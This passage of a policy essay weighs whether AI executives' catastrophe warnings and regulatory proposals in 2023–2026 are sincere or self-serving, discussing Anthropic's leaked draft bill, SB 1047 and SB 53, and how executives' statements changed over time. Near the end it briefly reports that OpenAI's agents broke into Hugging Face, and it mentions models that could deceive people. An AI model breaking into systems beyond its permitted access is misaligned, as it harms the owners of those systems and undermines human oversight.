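Rules that come too early can do damage, as the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976 did. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to establish AI's *marginal* risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems, before regulating it. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are not meaningful, because there are no past cases to check them against. Casado's firm has money at stake, but his argument doesn't depend on that, and academics with no AI company to protect make similar arguments.

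Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and favours regulation, offers some of the best support for having waited. In June, he conceded in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that it was hard to design the right policies before AI's larger effects had appeared. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree. Studying them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, even someone who feared a disaster had a reason to wait.

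Process rules have drawbacks too, and companies worry that the information these rules produce will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, which is the purpose of evidence. They add that the biggest developers had already promised to do much of this work voluntarily. The remaining concern is smaller developers, for whom the paperwork is a greater burden.

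Casper and colleagues also criticize a 2024 article by Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who wrote that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. The article did not disclose that five of the 17 had ties to companies, including one who was a vice president at Meta. The article later added a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming the companies. Readers should have had that information, but its omission doesn't make the argument wrong or show that the other twelve were insincere.

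### Who will help to produce the evidence?

People who sincerely want evidence should accept research that the industry doesn't control, and should be able to say what result would justify a rule. Supporting research in general isn't enough to show sincerity, since the cigarette makers paid for a great deal of it but kept control of the money and never said what finding would settle the matter.

Bommasani does well by this standard, because the California report he co-wrote a year later recommended legal protection for outsiders who test AI models in good faith.

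Meta's record is poor. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) reports that in the trial over addictive design in early 2026, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products. A defendant is entitled to make that argument, but Meta had halted its own study of people who stopped using Facebook, and it holds much of the data that outsiders would need to produce stronger evidence.

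The companies that opposed SB 1047 are harder to judge, because the bill combined process rules with legal liability for disasters, and a company could honestly want one without the other. California's next attempt, SB 53, kept mainly the disclosure duties, and Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead, which might have produced similar evidence.

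Amodei has admitted the weakness in voluntary disclosure. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes him as saying that although Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". He proposes giving outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, and METR's work inside Anthropic is a first version of this.

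### Warnings of catastrophe

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. No cigarette company ever issued a public warning as grave about smoking.

Kayser-Bril, who writes for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, thinks this is a new way to reach the old goal. In early 2023, politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, and the EU was negotiating its AI Act. He argues that executives' talk about the end of civilization made those problems seem small and presented the executives as the only people who could control the technology. He notes that even the nuclear industry always played down its worst accidents. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) describes a similar "cynical interpretation", in which regulators come to rely on the companies for guidance,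 which gives the companies more control over their own oversight.

The timing and some of the companies' behaviour fit this account. Elon Musk signed a call for a six-month pause in March 2023 and founded xAI the same year. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to soften parts of the AI Act while Altman was touring the world asking for regulation. But Kayser-Bril offers no document in which an executive describes such a plan, and he doubts that there was a secret agreement. The AI Act passed in 2024 with rules on both discrimination and the most powerful models, so any attempt to crowd out the subject of discrimination had failed.

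If the warnings worked as he says, they would resemble industrial distraction, but they could not work the way Coca-Cola's exercise research did. A future catastrophe doesn't explain why a hiring program rejected an applicant today, so believing that AI could cause a catastrophe gives nobody a reason to doubt that hiring programs do harm now.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms, in survey experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. People who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it doesn't rule out distraction in a legislature, where time spent on extinction leaves a committee less time for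 problems like discrimination.

The warnings are also older than the companies. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about machines that would design better machines. Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed. Amodei was working on the risks by 2016, as he recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), five years before he co-founded Anthropic. None of them had a chatbot business to protect at the time. Such beliefs can still help a company later. OpenAI, for example, recruited some of its first staff and donors by promising to build AI safely.

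Public warnings about AI have also caused problems for the companies. By October 2026, lawmakers and White House officials saw AI leaders as a "monumental political liability", according to Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*. The nonprofits that sued in November to stop AI development quoted executives' own words against them. But Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices. When he announced in November that the company would delay its next model, its shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The rise could have had other causes, but investors evidently didn't treat the delay as a disaster.

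### What they asked for in 2026

Support for binding rules is harder to explain as public relations, because such rules would limit the companies themselves. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were not speaking for their employers, and many presumably hold shares that could lose value if development slowed.

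On September 12, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. The four biggest developers endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). The federal government did not act quickly, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29.

Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing privately to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the bill's terms, which were much milder than the proposals Amodei published six weeks later.

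| | Anthropic's draft bill, leaked in October | Amodei's proposals, November |
|---|---|---|
| When the government could block a model | If it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | If its safety and security had not kept up with its abilities |
| What the government could block | Release or use | Release or training |
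| Who would test models | Registered evaluators, whom developers could pay | The government or licensed evaluators |
| State laws | Congress would override some of them | States could go further than federal law |

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged Anthropic's leaked draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which is already before Congress, and thought the draft might make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release. Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the company was on the defensive, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that it had promised changes.

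Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said that congressional offices had asked to see the company's June proposals as a bill, and that the ideas in the September essay were too new to include. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company that circulates a bill is telling lawmakers what it would settle for. Mowshowitz's argument is more convincing, because a legislator who has read the mild version has little reason to fight for the strict one. The draft counts against the company's support for strong regulation, but it is lobbying rather than obfuscation, because it shows what rules Anthropic would accept, not what it knew about its models.

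On November 30 Amodei published his new proposals, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman's memo appeared the same day, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He wrote that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of testing and audits, but the companies that make small custom models cannot.

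Sacks is right that fixed costs favour big companies, but by Parekh's account Amodei's rules would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, which exempts most of the small companies Sacks described. The objection is stronger for a challenger that is about to catch up. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had raised the related worry in September that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it proposed that everyone slow down. If all American developers have to wait 90 days, the leader keeps its lead over the others. It would lose ground only to developers outside the rules, such as those in China, which Amodei estimates are six to twelve months behind at most.

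The rules might well help Anthropic, but that wouldn't make the warnings false. A needed rule can also favour a company, as the ban on CFCs favoured DuPont.

Other critics complain that Anthropic is doing far too little. It has adopted its own waiting period, but of only 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that dangerous AI is six model generations away, which he considers optimistic. Waiting 14 days for each generation would total 84 days. Anthropic has also gone further, postponing work on its next model by at least six weeks, moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, and pausing the general release of new frontier models until it has better safeguards against misuse. Amodei describes these steps as experiments, so Anthropic can end them at any time.

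### Did the message change with the money?

If warnings were only a luxury for companies with little to lose, executives should have grown quieter as their revenue rose.

| Period | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Dario Amodei, Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2016 | Called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival | Co-wrote a paper on preventing accidents with AI |
| 2023 | Asked the Senate for a licensing agency, then said in November that he didn't expect extinction | Warned the Senate that AI could soon help people make biological weapons |
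| 2024–2025 | Wrote an essay that named only upheaval in jobs as a drawback, and told the Senate that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous" | Wrote a long essay about AI's benefits |
| 2026 | Backed slower development, and warned that even well-aligned AI might be beyond human control | Published a 20,000-word warning in January, then asked for a slowdown and for power to block training |

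Altman's record fits the suspicion until 2025. He went from asking for licences to opposing them in two years, while OpenAI became a very large business. He then reversed course when the company was even larger. Amodei's tone also became more optimistic in 2024, but his warnings grew sharper in the year that Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold. His January essay, which Kahn (2026) discussed in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, came well before the share sale.

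Amodei says he wants a slowdown now because AI has begun to speed up the building of better AI and because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Both are recent events that outsiders can partly check, so new evidence explains his position at least as well as a financial motive does. A financial motive doesn't explain much, because a cynic could attribute one equally well to the company in front or the company behind. A slowdown could protect Anthropic's lead, or it could give OpenAI, whose growth has stalled, time to catch up.

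Self-interest better explains the position of Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly all the competing AI developers. He rejected the September proposal when the heads of the big developers accepted it.

Altman's tone may also have changed without his beliefs changing. His optimism in 2024 and 2025 would count as obscuring research on risk if OpenAI had results at the time that contradicted it and he knew of them. Outsiders have not seen enough of the company's files from those years to know whether that was the case.
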